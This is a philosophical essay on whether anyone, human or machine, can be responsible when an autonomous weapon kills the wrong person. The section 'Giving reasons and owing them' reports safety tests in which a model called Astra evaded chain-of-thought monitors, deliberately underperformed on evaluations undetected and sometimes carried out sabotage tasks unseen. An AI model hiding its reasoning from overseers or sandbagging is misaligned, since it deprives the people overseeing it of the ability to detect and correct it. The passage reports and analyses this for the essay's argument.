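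The court might instead condemn every drone that uses the same weights, because any of them would have fired in the same position. An army might well ground them all as a precaution. But if each drone were a separate subject, punishing them all would be unjust, just as it would be unjust to imprison a guilty person's identical twin for having the same temperament. Ezekiel would have called this bearing another's guilt. If all the drones were one subject, punishing them all would not be unjust, but that subject would have been attacking one town while circling peacefully over many others.

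Engineers could reduce the problem by giving each drone its own lasting memory and letting it learn separately, so that after a year no two were alike. This is probably the easiest of the requirements to meet by design, but armies have little reason to do it because they want interchangeable weapons.

### Corporations as a precedent

Corporations also lack feelings and a single body, yet people routinely hold them responsible. A company can remain the same company after every employee has left, and a court can fine it even though it feels no pain. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List used this comparison to argue that machines could bear responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, sets out his reasoning.

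List holds that states and firms are agents because they have something like beliefs and desires and can act on them. They sometimes do things that can't be fully attributed to any of their members. He thinks truly autonomous AI would be an agent in the same way. It would also be fit to be held responsible if it could make moral judgements and respond to them, had the relevant knowledge and controlled what it did. List thinks AI could meet these conditions, at least in principle. In high-stakes settings, including many military ones, he thinks regulators should permit autonomous AI only if it meets them or someone has agreed to take on the liability.

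The reply to List points out that a corporation, unlike an AI system, is made up of its members. Some members are more responsible for the group because of the positions they hold, but nobody holds such a position in a machine. A corporation can also hold money to compensate the people it harms. Unless the law gave machines legal personhood, the developer would probably hold that money, and this would be ordinary corporate responsibility.

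Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that corporations differ from machines because they act only through human beings. Punishing a company can therefore push its shareholders and managers to change it, but nobody inside a machine could respond in that way. They imagine a racist programmer who builds a system for approving mortgages and later gives up his racist beliefs. The system goes on rejecting the same applicants, whereas a racist organisation would change if all its members gave up their racist beliefs.

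Bhargava and Velasquez leave open the possibility that machines can be responsible. They doubt that corporations are, because a corporation can do only what its members make it do, like a man whose brain is controlled by an evil neuroscientist. An autonomous machine is not controlled in this way, so they think it might be easier to argue for machine responsibility directly than to base the argument on corporate responsibility.

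List's comparison shows that a responsible entity need not have feelings of its own. But when a mining company floods a village, its chief executive can go there, understand why people are shouting at her and be ashamed. People like her enable the company to meet the requirement of understanding blame. A drone has no members who could do this for it. Its makers and commanders are not parts of it, so if they apologise to a victim's widow, they are apologising for their own actions.

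A legislature could still make the drone a legal person. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, explain that legal personhood can serve a purely practical purpose, such as setting certain assets apart, and implies no moral status. A compensation fund attached to the drone might leave the widow better off, but it would not make the drone's conduct any more blameworthy.

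### Giving reasons and owing them

Unlike the imagined drone, the leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 can produce explanations for their actions. Many write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they answer or act. A weapon that used such a model could leave a record stating that the man was carrying a tube on his shoulder, that he was near a known launch site and that no civilians were close by. It could also add a well-written apology.

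Such a record would help investigators only if it matched the process that led to the attack, and recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that it would. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to Forkast, a measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra.

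In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without the monitors catching it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

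These tests measured whether an overseer can spot misconduct by reading the chain of thought, not whether the chain of thought is accurate. A model could be easy to monitor and still leave out much of what influenced it. But if a model can plan sabotage without revealing the plan in its stated reasoning, an innocent-looking record does not prove that the decision was innocent. None of the tests involved choosing targets, and it is a separate question how often a model misstates its reasons without being asked to.

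The problem may get worse. Gizmodo's report on Astra noted that several OpenAI researchers had put their names to a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way of monitoring AI systems. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without written steps. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less alarmed about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

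If a machine explains its reasons inaccurately, that does not by itself show that it cannot be responsible, because people also misdescribe their motives. Yaalon may have been wrong about why he opposed the one-ton bomb in 2003, but he owed people an explanation. If he had made one up, he would have wronged the people he gave it to, and they could have demanded a better one.

Producing a justification is different from owing one. A press officer who joined the army last week could write an excellent defence of the strike on the surveyor without having to answer for it. Even a perfectly accurate chain of thought would not make a machine answerable, just as a precise record of why an airliner crashed does not make the flight recorder owe the passengers' families anything. To owe people an explanation, a machine would have to be able to let them down by withholding it, which again raises the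 question of whether it understands what it has done to them.

### Sending a responsible machine to war

The answer would change if a machine could revise the goals its makers gave it, understood why people blamed it, cared about the blame, and remained the same subject long enough to face the people blaming it. Engineers could test some of these conditions, for instance by checking whether a model keeps to a moral principle when doing so conflicts with its training. It would be much harder to find out whether the machine cared about being blamed.

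Sparrow thought that a responsible machine would have to express its inner states in ways that established their moral reality. This test was harder to pass in 2007 than it is now. A language model trained on human writing can express remorse fluently whether or not it feels any, so its words alone are poor evidence. Investigators would need evidence about how the system works internally and a theory of consciousness to interpret that evidence. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, thinks they would find nothing, because he does not believe any program will ever be conscious.

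Robillard also argues that a weapon which really made its own decisions would have rights, or at least interests that deserve moral concern. Sparrow had similarly concluded that machines able to suffer punishment would be "moral persons", and that their destruction in battle would be a death like any other soldier's. Armies want autonomous weapons partly so that fewer of their own soldiers die, and responsible machines would defeat that purpose.

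The Gradient's essay tries to avoid this result by giving its robots moral sensitivity but no pain and few projects of their own. The robots would then be responsible but have little or no moral status, so armies could send them to war freely. This is possible only if a machine can understand blame without caring about anything. If understanding blame takes more than machine guilt, a machine that understood it would have interests that could be harmed.

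That would not always make it wrong to send the machine to war. Human soldiers have the strongest possible claim not to die, and governments still send them, sometimes justifiably. But governments can usually say that their soldiers volunteered, or that they owed their country something as citizens. A machine might also say it was willing, but its makers would presumably have built it to be willing, so its consent would count for little.

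## Is any human responsible when a machine chooses the target, and does it matter if none is?

Even if the colonel's drone cannot be responsible for killing the surveyor, someone who built, bought or sent it may be. Often it is easy to say who. Oimann counts a case as easy when an engineer programs a weapon to target civilians or an operator uses one for an unlawful attack, since each is just using a tool to commit a crime. The colonel's case is not much harder, because he had read a report warning that his drone made this kind of mistake. In a hard case, a weapon does harm even though no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The dispute about responsibility gaps is mostly about these cases, and it began with machines that were not weapons.

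### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced that term for machines that learn. He starts from the usual conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, which people generally meet when they use ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and so passes control of it to anyone who follows the manual. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

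Sometimes nobody is at fault when control fails. Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that can learn. It films each stretch of ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not steer it there. The programmer can say that her software worked as she intended, and that the route depended on what the vehicle had recorded on Mars, which was not part of her program.

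In a traditional program, the programmer writes every instruction, so she can find an error and correct it. With a neural network, she has no written rules to inspect and can only test how it behaves. She loses still more control if the system goes on learning while people use it. Matthias's example is a group of lifts in an office tower. During a week-long conference on one floor, the software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and it should stop doing so when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make errors. One day it may strand an executive for half an hour and make him miss a meeting, even if the manufacturer can prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum.

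Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for such errors. He doesn't think giving up these machines is realistic, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap.

His examples show that nobody could have predicted a particular error, but this does not quite show that nobody is responsible for it. He himself notes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without warning of their dangers. The argument is also weaker for a weapon that stops learning before an army receives it, because its makers can test the version the army will use, even though they still cannot read its rules.

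### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow made a related argument about weapons three years later. In outline, it is:

1. An army may use a weapon only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, they cannot justly hold its programmers responsible for those deaths.
3. They cannot justly hold the commander who sent it responsible.
4. They cannot hold the weapon itself responsible.
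5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. Therefore an army may not use such a weapon.

Sparrow accepts that nobody could justly be blamed for some deaths in war, but he objects to weapons that make this the typical result. He uses "autonomous" for weapons that not only select and attack targets without help but also have something like beliefs, desires and values, which they revise through experience. He thought the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and he might say the same of the colonel's drone.

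In his central case, an unmanned aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. It has reasons for the attack, though bad ones. Perhaps it calculated that guarding the prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted revenge for the destruction of other machines. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

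The programmers have an excuse if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, because anyone who then sends it out takes over the responsibility. A more general excuse is that a machine that learns may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and the more autonomous it is, the more likely this becomes. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

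The commander seems easier to blame, and armies would like to hold him responsible for autonomous weapons as he is for artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells may land off target, and he is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow thinks this reasoning extends to autonomous weapons only if autonomy just means unpredictability. More autonomous weapons would then be less reliable, yet armies want them partly because they expect them to be more reliable than shells. Unlike a shell, an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence that choice but do not determine it, so anyone who blames him is blaming him for a decision he did not control.

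Sparrow argues that the aircraft cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. He thinks it is like a child soldier, not responsible for its actions but too independent for us to attribute them to the person who sent it.

The excuses for the programmers and the commander seem to conflict. If the programmers are blameless because they warned that the aircraft might bomb the wrong people, then the commander launched it knowing the risk, and it is hard to see why he should be blameless too. He has a good excuse only if nobody could have foreseen such a mistake, in which case the programmers could not have warned him about it.

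### Four gaps

Sparrow asks whom we should try for a war crime, which is a question about blame and punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is only one of several kinds of responsibility that can go missing. They distinguish four gaps, all of which could occur in the case of the aircraft:

- There is a *culpability gap* if nobody is to blame for the bombing, because nobody intended it or could have foreseen or prevented it.
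- There is a *moral accountability gap* if the people involved cannot explain to others why it happened. The commander may be as puzzled as the dead men's families.
- There is a *public accountability gap* if officials cannot explain the bombing to parliament or the public, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works.
- There is an *active responsibility gap* if the engineers and officers did not realise beforehand that it was their job to prevent such a thing, or lacked the training or motivation to do it.

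Moral accountability is roughly answerability, and it can exist without culpability, or culpability without it. Investigators with access to the software might discover exactly why the aircraft attacked and still find nobody to blame. Or everyone might agree that the commander had been reckless while nobody could explain the attack. But an active responsibility gap often makes someone culpable. An engineer who never asked what the aircraft would do when soldiers surrendered has done her job badly, even if she didn't know that asking was part of it.

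Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the culpability gap predates learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies could already cause harm for which no individual was clearly to blame. Learning machines make the problem worse because they involve more contributors and are harder to understand.

### Answering for a risk

Many philosophers deny there is a gap in Sparrow's case, usually because they think he excuses the commander too easily. Susanne Burri holds that someone who deploys a weapon knowing what it may do can be responsible for what it does. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. The simplest reason to agree is that a commander can leave the aircraft on the ground.

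*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that responsibility does not require control at the time of the harm. Suppose a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he is responsible for the injury because he knew about the danger when he decided to drive. Similarly, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not know whether or when it will kill civilians, but he knows, or should have found out, that it might.

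Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reach a similar conclusion from Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. They accept that nobody is fully responsible for some killings by children. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But when Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks, Kony and his lieutenants were clearly responsible for the children's killings. They had given weapons to people who were not competent to use them, and a commander who launches Sparrow's aircraft does much the same.

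This shows that the commander is responsible for launching the aircraft, but it is less obvious that he is responsible for these particular killings. Suppose two commanders read the same warning and launch identical aircraft. One aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers, while the other meets nobody and flies home. Both commanders took the same risk, and if it was reckless, both deserve criticism for it. The example of the driver suggests that the first commander is also responsible for the deaths, since we hold the driver responsible for the cyclist's injuries as well as for setting out.

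Even so, the commander is responsible for a less serious wrong than a human pilot would have been, because the pilot would have killed men he knew to be surrendering, whereas the commander was at worst reckless. If the aircraft really did decide to kill the men out of revenge, there was a deliberate killing for which no human is responsible. If "revenge" is only a figurative description of what the software did, nobody killed the men deliberately, and the only wrong to answer for is the commander's recklessness.

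The 2025 chapter concedes that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. How often this happens depends on how precisely we describe those consequences. An officer can realise that a weapon which chooses its own targets may attack people who are trying to surrender, even if nobody could have foreseen that an aircraft would do so to avenge other aircraft. A more serious limit on blame is that some risks are worth taking. A commander who did everything reasonable to reduce the danger and had good reason to accept the remaining risk still has to explain himself, but he is not to blame.

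Schieman asks in *The Soldier's Share* who takes on the soldier's part of the responsibility when a machine makes the final choice. His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had needed a waiver to enlist because of his criminal record. Before the murders he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and on a medical form he listed his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman argues that Green's superiors share the blame for leaving him on duty, and that a commander would be similarly to blame for using a weapon unfit to choose targets.

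The comparison also shows what might be missing when the killer is a machine. Green's superiors were to blame for failing to stop him, but nobody would think justice had been done if they alone had answered for the murders. Schieman himself says that Green's blame is more or less independent of theirs. His solution is that an autonomous weapon is a tool, like existing smart weapons, so the people who use it are responsible for what it does. That is plausible for any weapon likely to exist soon. But this solution depends on the claim about tools, not on the comparison with Green, who was not a tool. His case is more useful as a lesson in how much a commander ought to find out before sending a person or a machine to kill.

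### Does the weapon only carry out human decisions?

Robillard argues that there cannot be a responsibility gap. If a weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them. If it does not, its behaviour is the product of a complicated collective action by its programmers, its commanders and others, and they are responsible for all of it. He also worries that talk of a gap encourages these people to think they are not responsible.

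Child soldiers are a problem for this argument. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions without being fully responsible for them, so the ability to decide does not guarantee responsibility. According to Sparrow, his aircraft is in the same position. Given his doubts about machine consciousness, Robillard could reply that no machine will ever make decisions even in the way a child does.

It is still hard to say which human decision the aircraft carried out when it bombed the surrendering soldiers. Its programmers wanted it to spare such people, and the commander had sent it to attack others. They did decide to build and launch a machine that might do this, so the question is again one of responsibility for a risk. Robillard says the humans bear all the responsibility, but he also accepts that there can be genuine accidents for which nobody is responsible. If so, an autonomous weapon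 could cause one. His better point is that such accidents are not unique to autonomous weapons. The danger that engineers will use the gap as an excuse is a reason to discuss it carefully, but it isn't evidence that there is no gap.

### Organisations and contributors

Isaac Taylor agrees with Sparrow that sometimes no individual is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but argues that an organisation may be. In Sparrow's example, the air force bought the aircraft, set the safety standard and decided how much testing was enough, perhaps through committees in which nobody had the final say. It could therefore be responsible for taking the risk even if no single officer was. It could also compensate the families and ground the other aircraft, which the commander could not do by himself.

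But the air force, like the commander, did not decide to kill these particular men. Holding it responsible would also be a poor substitute if that let every individual avoid answering for what they had done. A general who says that "the institution" failed should be able to explain his own part in the failure, including which meeting he attended and how he voted.

Marcus Schulzke assigns responsibility to the many people who influence what the weapon does, both in the chain of command and among its civilian developers. Perhaps a designer rewarded the aircraft for destroying enemy units and forgot to penalise it for attacking people who had surrendered. A tester may have left surrenders out of the trials, and a planner may have sent the aircraft to a front where the enemy was collapsing. Each would then answer for a specific failure, and if Nozick was right that responsibility is not a fixed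 amount to be divided, one person's responsibility would not reduce another's.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* separates cases like this from true gaps with the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was poor. It was hard to work out who was responsible for what, but several people certainly were responsible. Schulzke's approach works well for disasters of this kind. It does not help if every contributor to the bombing did their job properly, because then none of them is to blame.

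In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that no allocation of responsibility to individuals can be legitimate once machines are autonomous enough. They think a legitimate allocation must meet four conditions. It must hold people responsible only for what they helped to cause, and only as far as they could foresee it. Somebody must always bear more than a trivial amount, and the allocation must account for all the responsibility there is. For each machine, they multiply how much it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how far it forms its beliefs independently of the supervisor's. If the result is above a threshold for every machine in the group, and humans and machines influence each other in a loop, no allocation meets all four conditions. More auditing does not help unless the machines also become less autonomous.

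As machines act more on information that people do not have, people can foresee less and so can fairly bear less responsibility, but the total to be allocated stays the same. The result therefore seems to depend heavily on the condition that a fixed amount of responsibility must be handed out in full, as in Nozick's bucket. Someone who rejects that condition can accept the proof and still hold the commander responsible for being reckless. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their predictions only on 3,000 simulated groups, so the paper is not evidence about how real armies work.

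### Tolerable failure rates

These replies leave open the hardest case, in which everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed people it should have spared. Simpson and Müller think this can be acceptable, and they explain why by comparing weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability it ought to have given what it costs, how useful it is and what happens if it fails. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But nobody is to blame for the deaths if it collapses in a flood that comes once in three hundred years and the money needed to withstand such a flood was better spent elsewhere.

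With weapons, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part, the weapon might still kill some civilians, but no one would be to blame. Simpson and Müller intend this for machines that are simpler than Sparrow's aircraft and that malfunction rather than choose their own ends. They would permit such weapons only if the weapons endanger enemy civilians less than an all-human force would and the danger is as low as is technologically feasible.

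One might object that the army is protecting its own soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller take this seriously because they do not think the total number of deaths is all that matters. In an example they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy would halve everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another would cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which gives 1 + 10 = 11 expected deaths. The uneven policy saves more lives, but the million people whose risk went up could fairly complain.

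Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons would be more like a policy that removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the other ten million. The soldiers who stay at home gain the most, but the civilians are also safer, so they have no similar complaint.

Suppose that human crews wrongly kill 10 people per 1,000 attacks, and machines wrongly kill 4. Using machines would save 6 of those lives, which is a strong reason to use them. A villager who knew only that her valley might be attacked would prefer the machines, and she would probably not change her mind if she learned that a human crew would feel guilty afterwards.

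If machines wrongly kill 4 people in 1,000 attacks and human crews would have killed 10, someone may still be to blame for the 4 deaths. If a cheap improvement to the sensors would have reduced the number to 2, someone is to blame for 2 deaths. The lower rate also does not guarantee that fewer people will die over a whole war. If machines make attacks so cheap and safe that the army launches 3,000 instead of 1,000, they will wrongly kill 12 people where human crews would have killed 10.

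The 4 also don't have to be among the 10 who would have died anyway. The machines may be much better than people at recognising children and worse at recognising surveyors with tripods. Surveyors would then be in greater danger than before, like the million people in Lenman's example, and they could make the same complaint. An average error rate can hide this, so an army that relies on Simpson and Müller's argument needs to know whom its weapons kill by mistake as well as how many.

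The figures also do not show who owes an explanation to the families of the four. But human crews make honest mistakes too, and some of the ten may have died without anyone being at fault. Using human crews therefore does not guarantee that someone is to blame for every death.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but they think Simpson and Müller take the hardest part for granted, which is what counts as reasonable care. We know roughly what that means in building a bridge, but it is much less clear for a system whose behaviour is hard to predict and depends on manufacturers, programmers and users all at once. This is a good reason to distrust a government that claims its weapons are within tolerance. It is less damaging to Simpson and Müller's principle, because a government that could not say how often its weapons kill the wrong people could not show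 that it had met their conditions.

### Would anyone miss the person responsible?

In a 2022 article, Peter Königs asks why responsibility gaps should trouble us. He considers the worries that such gaps would have bad consequences and that they would violate the rules of just war, and he finds neither convincing. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this position deflationist, and take it to imply that existing institutions can cope with whatever uncertainty remains.

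*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* supports a similar view by considering the purposes of holding people responsible. One purpose is to help prevent the same thing from happening again, but punishing someone may not be needed for that if a programmer can change the aircraft's software so that it never again bombs surrendering soldiers. Another is to affirm that the victims mattered, but the chapter argues that there are other ways to do this, such as a funeral.

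The argument about prevention depends on someone wanting to fix the software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people have less incentive to be careful if they can legitimately avoid blame. This is especially worrying with weapons, because an army has less reason to correct a fault that kills its enemies than a car company has to correct one that kills its customers. But inspections and fines could restore some of that incentive, so most of the harm may be preventable without finding a culprit each time.

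The suggestion about funerals is less convincing in war. The dead soldiers' own side will bury them, but it never doubted that they mattered. That acknowledgement has to come from the army that killed them. The elders in Deuteronomy 21 treat a death as serious without pretending to be guilty of it. An army could likewise hold an inquiry, publish its findings and apologise to the families. If it did all that, and nobody had been at fault, it is not clear that punishment would add anything worthwhile.

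### What the enemy is owed

Sparrow thinks that even if prevention worked perfectly, respect for an enemy would still require someone to accept responsibility, or at least be capable of bearing it, for the decision to kill him. Otherwise, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". The enemy's relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. This explains why people may kill in war only if someone can bear responsibility for each killing, a claim that the argument from Ezekiel left undefended.

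Thomas Nagel makes a related argument about human soldiers in *War and Massacre* (1972). He holds that even hostility is a relation between persons, so we should be able to justify what we do to an enemy to him, as a response to him. A soldier could offer that justification to a man who is shooting at him, but not to a child he kills to frighten her parents.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) applies this idea to autonomous weapons. He grants that the case for letting machines choose targets in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. But he argues that doing so fails to show respect for enemy soldiers, because in an important sense nobody decides whether they should live or die. Showing that the commander is responsible for taking a risk does not answer this objection, because even if he can tell a dead soldier's mother why he launched the aircraft, he may have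 no idea why it killed her son.

The objection also applies to enemy soldiers whom an army may permissibly kill. The invented figures of 10 and 4 include only people whom the army should not have killed. Sparrow thinks that respect is owed to enemy soldiers in general, so even a machine that never made a mistake would not satisfy him.

Landmines would fail this test, since the soldier who buries a mine does not know who will step on it and may be dead by the time someone does. Sparrow accepted this in 2007, writing that part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed. Many states have agreed not to use such mines, so the comparison does little to weaken his argument.

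Artillery is a harder case for his argument. Gunners fire at map references and often do not know who is there, yet few people think that shelling an enemy trench treats the men in it like vermin. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is "illusory" and cannot support a moral difference between them.

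Sparrow could answer that an artillery officer, even without knowing the names of the men in the trench, decides that whoever is holding it should be killed, and could explain why to their families. But a commander can use an autonomous weapon in almost the same way, by sending it to attack anyone carrying a rifle in that trench during the next five minutes. The commander has then decided at least as much as the artillery officer, and the weapon might spare a medic whom a shell would have killed. If he sends it to find and attack targets across a whole province for a month, he has decided very little about anyone it kills.

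Sparrow's distinction has some merit, but it is a matter of degree. The moral difference seems to depend on how much a person decided about whom to kill, where and when, and this does not neatly separate autonomous weapons from other kinds. Firing shells at random into the province, for example, would be no more respectful than sending the machine.

It is also doubtful that respect of this kind should always take priority over saving lives. In the invented example, an army that insists on human crews will wrongly kill 6 more people per 1,000 attacks. Those 6 are owed respect too, and it would be strange to tell their families that they died so that someone could explain the deaths. The argument from respect is stronger when nobody knows whether the machines would save any lives, as with a weapon that has never been used in war.

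An army that uses these machines could try to keep a human responsible by naming an officer to answer for whatever they do. Sparrow thought in 2007 that this would only shift the unfairness from the enemy to the officer, who might then face punishment for killings he did not control.

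## Is it enough for a person to accept the blame in advance?

If the army makes an officer responsible for an autonomous weapon against her will, she can fairly complain if a court punishes her for killings she did not control. She has less to complain about if she volunteered. Several writers have therefore proposed closing the responsibility gap by having someone accept responsibility for the weapon before it kills anyone.

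### The blank check

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's argument that neither the programmers nor the machine could be responsible for what his imagined aircraft does, but they think a willing person could be. A president or a general would agree, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame for whatever the machines did. They call this "blank check" responsibility because the signer is known but the amount is left open.

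Champagne and Tonkens argue that the signer needs no causal connection to the killing beyond the agreement itself. They compare this to language, where "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers treat it that way. They admit that scapegoating is similar, but a scapegoat has not consented. The signer knows the machines may do terrible things and is free to refuse the post. In return for accepting the blame, she gets the prestige of high office and the credit when the machines behave well. If someone forces her to sign, that person is responsible instead.

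Agreeing to take the blame would give a general good reason to be careful. If she might go to prison for a massacre, she would want to see the test results. Champagne and Tonkens, who do not endorse such weapons, think the army should not use the machines if nobody will sign the agreement. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since the answers might be enough to halt development. A cynic would expect the army to punish one general and then promote another who was willing to sign. Champagne and Tonkens reply that volunteers should become scarcer after each disaster. This may be too hopeful, because ambitious officers tend to think they will avoid such disasters.

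Their precedent is the captain of a ship, who takes the blame for what her officers do even if she had no part in it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes a captain asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. American navy regulations make her responsible, and she loses her command. But Filler adds that the navy does not punish leaders for every failure. It removes them for failing to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision, which is their own fault. If a captain had trained her officers well and one of them still ran down a fishing boat, the navy might replace her, but few people would think her guilty of killing the fishermen.

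### The moral gambit

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard object that the blank check makes someone responsible in name only, because of her rank and regardless of what she intended. In their proposal, responsibility cannot come with a job. Everyone who knowingly helps to design, build or use an autonomous weapon makes a *moral gambit*. They know that the weapon may do things nobody can predict, hope that it won't, and accept that if it does, they will be personally to blame and the blame will reflect on their character.

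Accepting the blame in advance is a lot to ask of an engineer or a lieutenant, so Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to help these people make an informed choice. An army should buy systems whose workings people can interpret, assess how predictable they are, and keep records of how engineers developed them. It should also have a procedure for correcting mistakes, though this would not cancel anyone's blame.

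Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill, such as those that disable equipment. With a lethal weapon, the person making the gambit would be risking other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, so nobody may gamble on whether a machine will recognise them. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but Taddeo and Blanchard think they did so on the understanding that if they were killed, a person would have intended it.

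This restriction is hard to apply consistently. A gunner who shells a trench also gambles with lives, including those of any civilians sheltering there. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the gunner knows roughly what a shell will do. But then their objection is to unpredictability, and it would not apply to a lethal autonomous weapon that was predictable enough. Their restriction also makes the gambit no help in the cases that worry people most. If the colonel had made the gambit before his drone killed the surveyor, Taddeo and Blanchard would say he had no right to make it.

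Under Brody's convention, the last human decision-maker is responsible whether or not anyone has agreed to it. The blank check puts responsibility at the top of the chain of command, but Brody's convention could put it near the bottom, on a sergeant who launched the drone because a colonel told him to.

### What can consent create?

Signing an agreement to accept blame in advance can make someone liable, but it is less clear that it can make her blameworthy. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects to this "blank check" with a dilemma. Suppose a general has signed, and a machine then kills surrendering soldiers. If she neglected to have it tested, she is at fault and deserves blame whether or not she signed. If she took every reasonable precaution and was right to accept the remaining risk, she is not at fault, and agreeing to take the blame does not change that. Similarly, Kiener argues,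 declaring yourself worthy of hatred does not make it fitting for others to hate you.

Champagne and Tonkens consider the objection that only the author of an act can be morally responsible for it. They answer that we might do without this requirement in automated warfare. But Kiener's dilemma is about fault, not authorship. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame the driver for the death, even though he caused it.

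In the Hebrew Bible, Moses seems to offer to take the blame for others. After the Israelites worship the golden calf, he asks God to forgive them, or else to blot him out of God's book (Exodus 32:32). Some readers think he is offering himself in their place, and others think he only means to share their fate. God answers that he will blot out whoever has sinned. On the first reading, God refuses to let a willing and innocent man take on other people's guilt, as one would expect from Ezekiel 18:20.

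Criminal courts sometimes convict people without proof of fault, which lawyers call *strict liability*. Kiener points out that this is mostly for minor regulatory offences that carry little stigma, whereas a conviction for massacring prisoners carries a great deal. Signing in advance makes the punishment somewhat fairer, because the general could have turned down the post. But she decides only once, before she knows what the machines will do. If she could accept or refuse responsibility for each mission, she would have more control, but she might refuse, which would reopen the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the army should then cancel the mission. That rule would be sensible, but it would not make her blameworthy if a mission she had accepted with good reason went wrong.

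Consent creates duties much more readily than it creates guilt. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay the bank if the friend disappears with the money. She owes what he owed, but she has not become dishonest. A general could similarly bind herself, or her government, to compensate the families of anyone an autonomous weapon wrongly kills.

Kiener (2025) thinks that people can also take on moral answerability, much as they take on an obligation by promising. Someone who says she will answer for a death then owes the family an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent another. She can say this before or after the death. In Kiener's view, victims have an interest in being owed an explanation, because otherwise others would be treating their loss as a misfortune like a flood. The offer must come from someone involved in making or using the weapon, since a stranger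 who offered to answer for the surveyor's death would probably insult his widow. Because answerability does not condemn anyone, an army could fairly make it a condition of command.

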